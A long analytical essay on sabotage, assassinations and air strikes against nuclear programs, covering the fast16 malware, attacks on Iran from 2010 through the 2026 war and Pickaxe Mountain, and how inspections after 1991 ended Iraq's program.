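In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described another sabotage program, called fast16, with parts dating from about 2005. Its researchers had found a copy in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until they analysed it with AI. Symantec's *Fast16* then established that the program altered computer simulations of explosives squeezing a uranium core. It did nothing until the simulated uranium reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density reached only under extreme compression, and then made the reported pressure lower than the real result. Engineers could conclude that a good design had failed and waste months trying to fix it.

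Fast16 could make the designers doubt their own work, even if they had copies of their drawings that would survive bombing. The program recognised up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to older software when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then adapted fast16 to it. If so, the attackers followed the work closely for years.

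Nobody outside the operation knows what fast16 achieved. David Albright, in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, thinks Iran was the target but does not rule out North Korea or Syria. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, but Albright thinks simulations continued on a much smaller scale. If he is right, fast16 may have misled a small team without delaying a bomb, because Iran had not decided to build one and had no highly enriched uranium for it.

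### Killings, explosions and a power failure

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four men connected with Iran's nuclear program, three with bombs and one with a gun. Most outside analysts blame Israel. One of the dead helped run purchasing for Natanz. A fifth man, the physicist Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation three months later.

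The killings may have frightened off recruits or forced scientists to live under guard, but their effect does not show in the figures for enrichment output. Enrichment depended on thousands of people and on methods Iran had already mastered. Killing a weapon designer might matter more, since fewer people do that work, but Iran's weapon design effort was too secret for outsiders to measure the loss.

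The killings stopped after 2012, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in an agreement with the United States and five other powers. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. A new series of attacks began two years later, and Iran responded to them more openly.

| Date | Event | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the nuclear agreement | Kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them from July 2019 |
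| July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Began building a replacement inside a nearby mountain |
| November 2020 | Assassins kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the weapons program | Passed a law requiring 20% enrichment, which began in January 2021 |
| April 2021 | A power failure damages centrifuges at Natanz | Began enriching to 60% within a week |
| June 2021 | A drone attack damages a centrifuge workshop at Karaj | Kept inspectors from replacing their cameras there for about six months |

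Israel did not officially claim these attacks, but in a June 2021 television interview Yossi Cohen, the newly retired head of its foreign intelligence service, came close to confirming its role in some of them.

The April 2021 power cut at Natanz did more harm than an ordinary one because the backup supply was lost too. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that without backup power, centrifuges slow down too abruptly, so they vibrate and some break. Unnamed intelligence officials told the New York Times that repairs could take nine months. The IAEA's next report showed that Iran's total stock of enriched uranium had still grown by 273 kilograms in about three months, roughly half the previous quarter's increase.

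The attack slowed enrichment more visibly than Stuxnet had, but Iran responded by enriching some of its uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. In the example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, going from 20% to about 90% means removing 27 more unwanted atoms, and reaching 60% removes about 23 of them. By late May 2021 Iran had made only 2.4 kilograms at 60%, far too little for a bomb, but it had shown that it could enrich to that level in a damaged plant.

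### Why Iran went to 60%

The American withdrawal better explains why Iran expanded enrichment at all. Iran broke the agreement's limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on enrichment levels in July 2019, a year before the explosion at Natanz. By the summer of 2020 its stock was already several times the limit. Stuxnet and the earlier killings had not stopped Iran from negotiating limits in 2013 and 2015. Sanctions relief gave Iran a strong reason to put up with sabotage, but after 2018 it was getting very little relief.

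The attacks seem to have had more influence on the timing of the later steps. Between July 2019 and the end of 2020, Iran enriched uranium to no more than 4.5%. It went to 20% about five weeks after Fakhrizadeh's death and announced 60% two days after the power failure at Natanz. The law requiring 20% had been before parliament since the summer, so the killing probably sped it up rather than inspiring it. But President Hassan Rouhani openly presented 60% as a response to the attack on Natanz.

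Iran also had a motive for enriching to 60% that did not depend on the sabotage. Talks on reviving the agreement had started in Vienna five days before the power failure, and a stock of 60% uranium would give its negotiators something to trade. Iran might have taken this step later in the talks anyway. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said publicly in February 2021 that it could go to 60% if it needed to. But Iran did not do so until after the power failure, and then it acted within a week. The withdrawal probably removed Iran's reason for restraint, and the sabotage then led it to enrich to higher levels sooner than it otherwise would have.

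Iran's response differed from Iraq's in 1981, when a raid pushed the Iraqi program into hiding. Iran announced its higher enrichment and let inspectors measure it, partly to show that attacks would leave its enemies worse off. It hid other parts of the program. Iran built its new assembly hall under a mountain, and the dispute over cameras at Karaj left inspectors unsure how many centrifuge parts it had made.

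### The price of secrecy

A government that does not know it is under attack has no reason to retaliate, and one that suspects an attack without proof can pretend nothing serious happened, as Syria did in 2007. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that hostile software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Lindsay argues that cyber attacks appeal most to states when deterrence is working. By that reasoning, Washington chose a cyber attack partly because it feared how Iran might respond to an open attack.

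Secrecy did not prevent all retaliation. In February 2012, a month after the fourth killing, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia, and Israel blamed Iran. That August a cyberattack wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran for that too. By then Sanger's report had appeared and new sanctions were cutting Iran's oil exports, so it is uncertain how much of this was revenge for Stuxnet. Even together, these attacks fell far short of the war that planners feared an air raid might start.

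The need to stay hidden also limited the damage. In 2010 Iran ran about 4,000 centrifuges and, by Langner's count, had another 5,000 ready for use. Langner estimates that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran no longer than the slow sabotage did, and would have revealed the attack. He notes that a 1981 earthquake destroyed about 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges, but Pakistan still built the bomb.

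The attackers exposed the operation by trying to reach more machines. The early version of Stuxnet spread only when someone carried it to the right computer. The 2009 version could copy itself through local networks and on USB sticks, probably because the attackers no longer had direct access to the plant. It eventually infected about 100,000 computers around the world, and a small security company in Belarus found it in 2010. The officials Sanger cites blamed a programming error that let it spread beyond Natanz on an engineer's laptop. Langner considers that technically impossible and thinks contractors carried it from one customer to the next.

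Discovery made the attack much harder to repeat. In August 2010 Iran's telephone company cut the links between infected computers and the attackers' servers. According to TradeArabia, Albright and colleagues judged in early 2011 that Iran had probably cleaned its control systems, and that Stuxnet was unlikely to destroy more centrifuges if Iran stayed careful. A new attack would need another weakness to exploit, more testing and probably another insider. Fast16 seems to have lasted through many software updates, but it only falsified results and broke nothing an engineer could examine.

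The attacks of 2020 and 2021 each did more damage, but everyone could see it. Iran could not blame a faulty part for a wrecked building or a blacked-out plant, and its leaders were under pressure at home to respond. The remaining targets were also deeper underground. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites openly.

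## Repeated bombing of a dispersed program: Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. No earlier program had faced attackers with so large an advantage. Their aircraft met little resistance, their intelligence services had studied the main sites for years, and the attackers could strike again. But Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria had been, because its program was largely home-grown and spread over many sites, several of them underground.

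### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. More than 200 aircraft struck about 100 targets in the opening wave, and agents inside Iran attacked its air defences with smuggled drones. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists during the campaign, including Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bombing in November 2010.

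Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant about 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The United States had the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb carried by the B-2 stealth bomber. Early on 22 June, seven B-2s dropped 14 of these bombs, 12 on Fordow and two on the underground halls at Natanz, while a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. This was the GBU-57's first use in combat. *B-2 Pilots Tell the Story of Operation Midnight Hammer* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the crews prepared for months and flew for 37 hours from Missouri and back, while other B-2s flew as decoys. The 14 bombs weighed 420,000 pounds in total. *How the US bombarded Iranian nuclear sites while avoiding detection* (Amiri and Kinnard, 2025) gives that figure as the weight of the explosives, but most of it is steel casing, which lets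 the bomb bore into the ground before it explodes.

At Fordow, detailed knowledge of the site partly made up for the limited depth a bomb can reach. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained afterwards that the crews aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts instead of trying to blast through the whole mountain. The first bomb broke the concrete cap that Iran had put over the shaft, the next four were meant to fall down the opening and explode inside, and the sixth was a spare. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, recounts that the plan drew on more than 15 years of study, including the work of two Defense Department specialists who had watched Iran dig the site.

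| Site | Purpose | Attack in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Main enrichment plants | Israel destroyed the plant above ground and the power supply; the United States bombed the underground halls |
| Fordow | Enrichment inside a mountain, up to 60% | The United States dropped 12 penetrating bombs |
| Isfahan | Uranium conversion, uranium metal, storage tunnels | Israel bombed the buildings; the United States fired cruise missiles |
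| Arak | Unfinished heavy-water reactor | Israel bombed it |
| Karaj and Tehran | Centrifuge workshops | Israel bombed them |
| Bushehr | Power reactor | None |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Tunnels under construction near Natanz | None |

Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and fired a smaller salvo at an American base in Qatar. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead on its own side. Israel had lost no crewed aircraft when a ceasefire took hold on 24 June. But American forces reportedly fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors to defend against Iran's missiles, using a large part of a stock that takes years to replace.

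### What the estimates of delay measured

On the night of the American raid, President Trump said that Iran's main enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated." Three days later, a leaked report from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated the setback at a few months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it was years, and Trump said it was decades. A week after the leak, as Croucher recounts, the Pentagon's spokesman gave an estimate of one to two years.

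These figures describe different things, although the officials who gave them seldom explained how.

| Source | Setback | What it probably measured |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | "Obliterated" | Physical damage at the three sites the United States attacked |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months | Time for Iran to resume work with what had survived |
| Pentagon spokesman | One to two years | Loss of capacity across the whole program |

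Trump's word gives no length of time. It could be accurate for every centrifuge hall at Natanz and Fordow, and Iran could still have a short route to a bomb if enough uranium and spare equipment had survived elsewhere.

The agency's analysts had only about a day's information. They reportedly judged that the bombs had sealed some entrances without collapsing the rooms below, and that Iran had moved much of its uranium beforehand. On those assumptions, an estimated setback of months is reasonable, because workers can dig out an entrance much faster than they can build an enrichment plant.

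The longer estimate probably gave more weight to other losses. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, including the plant at Isfahan for turning uranium into the metal needed for a bomb core. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in the same week that Iran could have a few cascades of centrifuges running again within months. Both could have been right, since a few cascades were a very small part of what Iran had lost.

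These estimates are not delays in the strict sense, because American intelligence had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, so there was no completion date to postpone. Analysts could estimate only how long Iran would need if its leaders decided to build one. Before the strikes, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a first bomb in a week or two, but by most estimates it would have needed many more months to turn that uranium into a weapon.

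Later events have not shown which estimate was best. By early December 2026, more than 17 months after the raid, Iran had not tested a bomb. That is consistent with a two-year setback, but also with a three-month setback followed by a decision not to build a bomb. The second war also interrupted whatever work was under way.

### The uranium

When the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA, and no inspector has seen it since. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms each, if Iran enriched it further with little waste. Iran stores it as uranium hexafluoride, which weighs about 650 kilograms without its containers, so a few trucks could carry the whole stock.

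This uranium needs very little further work to reach weapons grade. Making enough 90% uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, when starting from natural uranium, but only about 60 when starting from uranium already at 60%. An IR-6, one of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, can do around five units a year, so a single cascade of 174 could produce enough for one bomb in about a month. That cascade would require about 1% of the roughly 20,000 centrifuges Iran had installed before the strikes.

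The surviving uranium therefore makes the loss of the enrichment plants much less important for a first bomb. Iran would still have to install the cascade, turn the product into metal and build a working weapon, and the strikes probably set back the last two steps. The loss matters more for the size of an arsenal. Between mid-May and 13 June 2025, Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew by about 32 kilograms. At that rate, Iran would have added more than 600 kilograms by early December 2026, enough for about 15 more bombs. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November 2025 that the country was not enriching uranium anywhere, because its plants had been attacked. If that is still true, the strikes have prevented a large increase in the stock.

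Most of the uranium is probably still where it was in June 2025. Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) reports that Grossi told a Russian news agency that the IAEA believed the stocks were still at those facilities. Analysts think the largest share is in tunnels at Isfahan. Caine reportedly told senators that the United States had not used its penetrating bombs there because the tunnels were too deep, so it aimed cruise missiles at the entrances and the buildings above ground. In early 2026, satellite images showed that Iran had filled the entrances with earth. This protects the tunnels from bombs and commandos, but anyone removing the uranium would have to dig for it, probably in view of satellites.

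The evidence that Iran moved some of the stock is weaker. Satellite pictures taken three days before the American raid showed 16 trucks near the entrance to Fordow, but American officials said the trucks were there for work to seal the shafts. Yeung (2026) reported for CNN, in *What is Pickaxe Mountain*, that Israel believes part of the stock is now inside Pickaxe Mountain. Israel has not published any proof of this.

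Iran may also have an enrichment plant that nobody outside the country has seen. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) on 13 November. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnel network that the Americans attacked. It may be an empty hall, since Iran had only just announced it. But a working plant beside the uranium would be the most dangerous arrangement for Iran's enemies, because Iran could enrich the stock without moving it into the open.

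A ground operation could have removed much of this uncertainty. The United States considered sending troops to seize the uranium in 2026 but rejected the plan. Isfahan is about 300 kilometres from the coast, so the troops would have had to fly in with heavy digging equipment and hold the area while engineers cleared the tunnels. They would then have had to carry out possibly damaged cylinders of a corrosive, toxic compound while under attack from the Iranian army. Israel had rejected a commando raid on Osirak for similar reasons, even though that reactor was above ground. Complete control of the air did not give the United States access to the uranium, although there were only a few truckloads of it and the United States thought it knew roughly where they were.

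### The second war

The two countries attacked again eight months after the ceasefire. This time they aimed at much more than the nuclear program, including Iran's missiles, navy and leaders. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Nuclear sites were a small share of the targets, probably because the 2025 campaign had left few of them standing above ground. Early in the war the IAEA reported damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. Israel later bombed a heavy-water plant near Arak, a plant at Ardakan that processes uranium ore, and a compound near Tehran that it described as a secret centre for weapons research. Losing the ore plant would slow a program that had to start from natural uranium, but it does not affect the uranium Iran has already enriched.

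The attackers did not destroy the power reactor at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and could contaminate the Gulf if a bomb broke it open. They also did not attack Pickaxe Mountain or remove the uranium at Isfahan. After two rounds of bombing, the attackers had thus been unable or unwilling to reach the assets that would help Iran most in building a first weapon.

A ceasefire in April led to an interim agreement in June. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran was to dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, according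 to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026).

The arrangement soon broke down. By early September American forces were again striking Iran, which answered with missiles and drones (Associated Press, *US military completes latest strikes against Iran*, 2026). On 6 November the United States struck an Iranian air defence system while leaders in Tehran considered proposals from mediators (KSL, *US military carries out targeted strikes on Iran*). Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November.

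Iran could do much more damage in this war than Iraq or Syria had done after the Israeli raids. The deadliest attack on US troops in the war, a drone strike in Kuwait, killed six soldiers, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Iran also disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. The United States responded by blockading Iranian ports and escorting merchant ships.

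On 4 December 2026 the conflict was still unresolved. American forces had turned back at least 163 vessels under the blockade and guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait in recent months, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Tankers were still being attacked. Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Trump argued that the blockade was working well enough that the United States needed neither more bombing nor a deal, but said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

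### Pickaxe Mountain

At Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz, Iran began building a replacement for the centrifuge assembly hall it lost in 2020. Croucher reports that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the tunnels there after June 2025. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, writes that Western intelligence agencies have tracked centrifuges going in since autumn 2025.

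Independent analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute that has tracked the site in satellite images for six years, can neither confirm nor refute the reports that it contains centrifuges, according to Croucher. This does little to weaken the governments' account, because pictures of tunnel entrances cannot show what is in a covered truck, and the governments may have informants or intercepted messages that they cannot publish. They also have a reason to present the site as dangerous if they want support for another attack. Even if centrifuges are stored there, they cannot enrich uranium until engineers connect them to pipes and power.

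Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said that satellite images cannot show the site's purpose and that inspectors should verify it, but his government has not let any inspectors in.

The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the halls are at least 100 metres underground. The GBU-57 reportedly penetrates about 60 metres, and granite would stop it sooner than soil. Croucher cites analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London who thought an attacker would probably have to hit the same point several times to reach such depths, with each bomb deepening the hole. Ben-Yishai writes that an attack would require accuracy to within metres, proof of nuclear activity and a replenished American stock of the bombs.

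The method used at Fordow depended on knowing where the ventilation shafts were and where they led. No plans of Pickaxe are public, and no inspector has been inside, whereas the IAEA had visited Fordow regularly for years. The Institute's latest terrain study suggests that the halls may lie on several levels, so a bomb that reached one might leave others usable. American planners seem to be working on the problem. Trevithick (2026), in *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*, reported on construction at a New Mexico site where the military tests weapons against underground targets.

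An attacker could also make the halls useless without destroying them. An underground plant needs electricity, air, deliveries and people from outside. A task force of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which favours a hard line on Iran, would count an attack as successful if it left the site "inoperable and inaccessible". The London analysts thought that collapsing the entrances would buy time, but that Iran would probably start digging almost at once unless the attacker kept striking. This plan does not require bombs that can reach the halls, but the attacker has to watch the mountain and bomb it again for as long as the danger lasts.

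A nuclear weapon would be powerful enough to destroy Pickaxe. A 2005 study by the US National Research Council found that a 300-kiloton weapon that burrowed into the ground before exploding could severely damage granite tunnels about 150 metres down. No such weapon can burrow deep enough to contain its fallout. The television host Tucker Carlson has claimed, without offering proof, that Washington is considering a nuclear attack on Pickaxe. Trump said in October 2026 that he would not use a nuclear weapon. America's most powerful weapons are therefore of little use here, as they were during the Berlin blockade.

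Trump has threatened to bomb the mountain since at least July 2026, and in early November he said it could be done within an hour. Neither the United States nor Israel had announced a strike on it by 4 December.

### Signs of rebuilding

Grossi said in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no repair of the damaged sites. This is the best public evidence that the effects of the bombing have lasted. Natanz and Fordow held nearly all of Iran's known enrichment capacity, and 16 months after the first attack Iran had apparently not begun to restore either. By comparison, Iran enriched uranium to 60% within a week of the power failure at Natanz in 2021.

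But a country that expects more air raids has little reason to rebuild at a site its enemies have already bombed. Iraq worked at other sites after the 1981 strike. If Iran is rebuilding, the work is probably in places such as Pickaxe, undeclared parts of Isfahan, or small workshops. Satellites are good at detecting new roofs over known plants but much worse at finding a single centrifuge cascade in a tunnel.

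The loss of inspections makes such work harder to rule out. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), it has since allowed occasional visits to undamaged sites such as Bushehr, but not to the bombed ones, and has not given an updated account of its nuclear material. On 9 September the agency's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

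The United States was also offering rewards in November for information about the program. This suggests that American officials did not think they knew enough, though it does not prove that their intelligence is poor, since intelligence services often advertise for informants. In June 2025 the attackers could check much of their intelligence against inspectors' reports that gave the number of centrifuges in each hall and the weight of uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Those figures are now a year and a half old. The June attack ended the arrangement that produced them, so each further round of bombing has to begin with less information.

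Iran could be refusing inspections to hide a weapons project, but other motives would also explain what it has done so far. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board in September that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November he said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. Iran might also fear that an inspector's report on surviving equipment would guide the next attack, or might want to save inspections as something to trade for an end to sanctions.

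### Does Iran now want a bomb more?

One argument holds that the attacks gave Iran more reason to build a weapon. For years Iran enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs but stopped short of a weapon, apparently hoping that the ability to build one quickly would deter an attack. It has now suffered two wars in nine months. Its leaders can compare this with the experience of North Korea, which built bombs and which nobody has bombed. Khamenei had also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. How binding the ruling was had always been open to dispute, but his death removed the person with the most authority to uphold it. If the argument is right, Iran is a case of Silverstone's preventive war paradox.

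Iran's public conduct gives some support to the opposite view. By the autumn of 2026 it had not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although members of its parliament had called for withdrawal. In June it agreed in principle to dilute the material it would need for a quick bomb. Pezeshkian said on American television in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. This is only moderate evidence, because a state determined to build a bomb might say and sign the same things to gain time.

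Fear of another attack could also restrain Iran, even if its leaders want a bomb. Israeli intelligence knew where individual scientists lived, and an attempt to open the Isfahan tunnels might provoke an airstrike within hours. An Iranian leader could believe more strongly than before that the country needs a bomb and still think that trying to build one would be the surest way to another war. In terms of the earlier model, the strikes may have increased the effort Iran wants to make but reduced the effort it dares to make. No published evidence shows that its leaders have ordered a weapon.

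If the wars have increased Iran's desire for a bomb, that desire will outlast the damage. Engineers can replace centrifuges in a few years, and the attackers' advantage may shrink with a change of government or a shortage of bombs. The memory of being attacked without a deterrent could influence Iranian policy for a generation.

### Can the bombing continue?

Eisenstadt had already argued that a preventive strike could be worthwhile even if the program partly survived and tried to rebuild, as long as the attacker made good use of the time it gained.

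The June 2025 campaign did fairly well by the aims he had set. It destroyed Iran's main enrichment plants, ended in 12 days without a wider regional war, and left both attackers willing and able to strike again. The 2026 war has gone much worse by the same aims. It spread to Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, was still unsettled after nine months, and left Iran in control of the uranium and Pickaxe Mountain. The Islamic Republic also survived the killing of Khamenei, an upheaval that might have ended the program.

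CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable, according to Croucher. Supplies are one reason. The United States used 14 of its largest penetrating bombs in one night, and more than a year later Ben-Yishai still listed replacing them as a condition for attacking Pickaxe. Interceptors are scarce too. Politics may limit the attacks more than supplies do, because each round reopens the dispute in Washington over what the last one achieved, and allies face the retaliation. Repeating the attacks at the interval between the two wars would mean about 15 rounds in ten years, and the attackers would have to find the important targets in time for nearly every round.

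Later rounds of bombing might not need to be as large as the first, but Iran could answer even small raids by threatening shipping, as it did in the 2026 war. Such threats hurt countries that had no part in the bombing. Iran has lost much of its air defence, its known plants are in ruins, and a single raid on a newly opened tunnel would be a far smaller undertaking than a war. Israel has carried out frequent small strikes against enemies in Lebanon and Syria for years, but its neighbours had no comparable way to retaliate.

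By December 2026 the United States had largely turned from bombing to the blockade. A blockade can deprive Iran of money and imported parts, and it puts fewer aircrews at risk, but it cannot remove or destroy uranium already in the country. A cascade of 174 centrifuges also needs few imports beyond what Iran already has.

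## What did end programs: occupation, inspection and agreement

The attacks on Iran have not settled whether its program will end. Programs in Iraq, Germany, Libya and South Africa did end, and none has restarted. In Germany and Iraq, defeat in war let outsiders search the country. Libya gave up its program in a bargain, and South Africa did so by choice. These cases suggest that a lasting halt needs either outside access to the country or the target's consent. Consent has to mean an act, such as opening sites or handing over equipment. If it meant only not restarting, every lasting halt would count as consent and no case could disprove the claim.

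### What the bombers missed in Iraq

The GAO, the US government's audit office, noted that the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War lasted 43 days and that few Americans died in it. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) counted about 970 strikes on nuclear, biological and chemical targets, most of them chemical. Its figures for nuclear sites show that the planners knew little about them.

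| Iraqi nuclear sites | Number |
|---|---|
| On the main target list the day before the bombing began | 2 |
| Identified as nuclear by the end of the war | 8 |
| Judged destroyed at the end of the war | 5 |
| Found by inspectors by the end of October 1991 | 21 |

The planners started with the Tuwaitha research centre and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. Six weeks later they knew about eight sites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged five destroyed, two damaged and one still working. Inspectors counted 21 sites and classed 16 of them as main facilities.

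What happened to some of the other sites depended on luck. At Ash Sharqat, Iraq had nearly finished an electromagnetic separation plant that could have produced 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. American aircraft destroyed it because planners thought it was a missile site. A Pentagon spokesman said that Al Furat, where Iraq made centrifuges, escaped because planners thought it was a general industrial plant (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

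The Air Force survey concluded that bombing alone had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb. Once the war began, Iraq moved nuclear fuel and important machinery into fields and other places near its known sites, so even accurate bombs hit buildings that no longer held them. The survey also criticised planners for hardly considering how much such tricks could undermine precision bombing. Its verdict may be a little harsh, since Iraq lost an enrichment plant that was 85% complete, but the designs, staff, reactor fuel and much of the equipment survived.

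### Inspection after a defeat

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and surrender its nuclear material and equipment, and the ban on its oil exports would stay until it did. IAEA inspectors could now go to sites Iraq had not declared, take documents, and destroy or remove what they found.

Under the old rules, Iraq had been able to time its planned seizure of the reactor fuel to follow a routine inspection in November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Inspectors took the fuel out of the country under the new rules, and the last of it left for Russia in February 1994.

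Saddam at first tried to hide the whole weapons program. That spring, Iraq gave the IAEA a list of sites that left out every plant it had built specially for the program. In June, inspectors near Falluja photographed trucks carrying away huge magnets from the separation machines while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program within two weeks. In September, another team found bomb-design papers in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with copies. According to the Air Force survey, that inspection produced the first conclusive evidence that Iraq was designing an implosion bomb.

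Inspectors used papers to find equipment, and equipment to find more papers. A purchase record, for example, could reveal a machine that inspectors could then demand to see. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed items that inspectors knew or had heard about but had not yet found, including foreign machine tools for centrifuges, which Iraq had removed from buildings to hide them from inspectors. Inspectors oversaw the destruction or disabling of the magnets and other separation equipment, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). In spring 1992 they had the main buildings at Al Atheer, the bomb-design centre, blown up.

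By then Iraq was cooperating more. The IAEA (1992) reported after its tenth inspection that Iraqi officials wanted to "turn the page" and remove an obstacle to the lifting of sanctions. They were still withholding information. Although inspectors had almost unlimited legal rights, they took four years to learn of Iraq's wartime plan to make a bomb from the reactor fuel. Iraq admitted to the plan and handed over a large store of documents only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected.

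### Four years without inspectors

Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. That December, American and British forces bombed about 100 targets over four nights, including missile factories, air defences and the headquarters of Saddam's security services. The Pentagon estimated that the raids set back Iraqi missile work by at least a year. They had no effect on the nuclear program because it no longer existed. The inspectors had left just before the raids, and Iraq did not let them return until November 2002.

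The best account of those years comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American team under Charles Duelfer that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the team concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had decayed ever since. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the program. Many of the officials it questioned feared prosecution and had reason to play down what they had done, so the team checked their statements against captured documents. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run the program, also told the BBC that Iraq had destroyed everything and never restarted, according to a summary of the interview in OODA Loop's *Iraq Gave Up on Nukes in 1991, Had No WMD*. He too had an interest in saying so, but nobody has found a site or a document that contradicts him.

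Saddam had not lost interest. From about 1992 his government moved nuclear scientists into related military jobs to preserve their skills, and forbade them to quit or leave the country. Two scientists kept enrichment documents and equipment, apparently on their own initiative, because they believed the work would resume. Several senior officials told Duelfer's team they had assumed Saddam would restart the program once sanctions ended. But he had no written plan to do so, and his first aim was to get the sanctions lifted.

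The UN had let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so its missile program still had factories and working teams. After inspectors left, Iraq imported at least 380 rocket engines and drew up plans for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though none reached production. Under the same sanctions, it did not revive its nuclear program, which had lost its industrial base. The comparison suggests that destroying the equipment mattered, although it is imperfect because missiles were also less likely than a bomb program to provoke an attack.

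### What stopped Iraq

Defeat made Saddam accept inspectors with powers he would never otherwise have allowed, but it did not end the program by itself. He stayed in office, kept his scientists and at first lied about nearly everything. If the coalition had not demanded inspections after the ceasefire, Iraq would have had some 20 sites to rebuild from and a rough idea of which ones its enemies knew about.

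Bombing contributed most where it destroyed large plants that Iraq could not easily replace. Inspectors then found what the bombers had missed and kept Iraq from rebuilding with what survived. Iraq had also accepted inspectors throughout the 1980s, while its secret program grew, so their presence alone can't explain why inspections worked after 1991. By then, inspectors could look for what Iraq had not declared, and Iraq was penalized for refusing them.

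Sanctions and the loss of equipment are the most likely reasons Saddam did not restart the program, even after 1998. But the sanctions were failing. The Iraq Survey Group calculated that Iraq earned about $11 billion outside UN controls between the early 1990s and 2003, and judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. If they had collapsed and Saddam had stayed in power, Iraq might well have tried again. The halt lasted 12 years under pressure, and because of the invasion we can't know whether it would have continued once the pressure ended.

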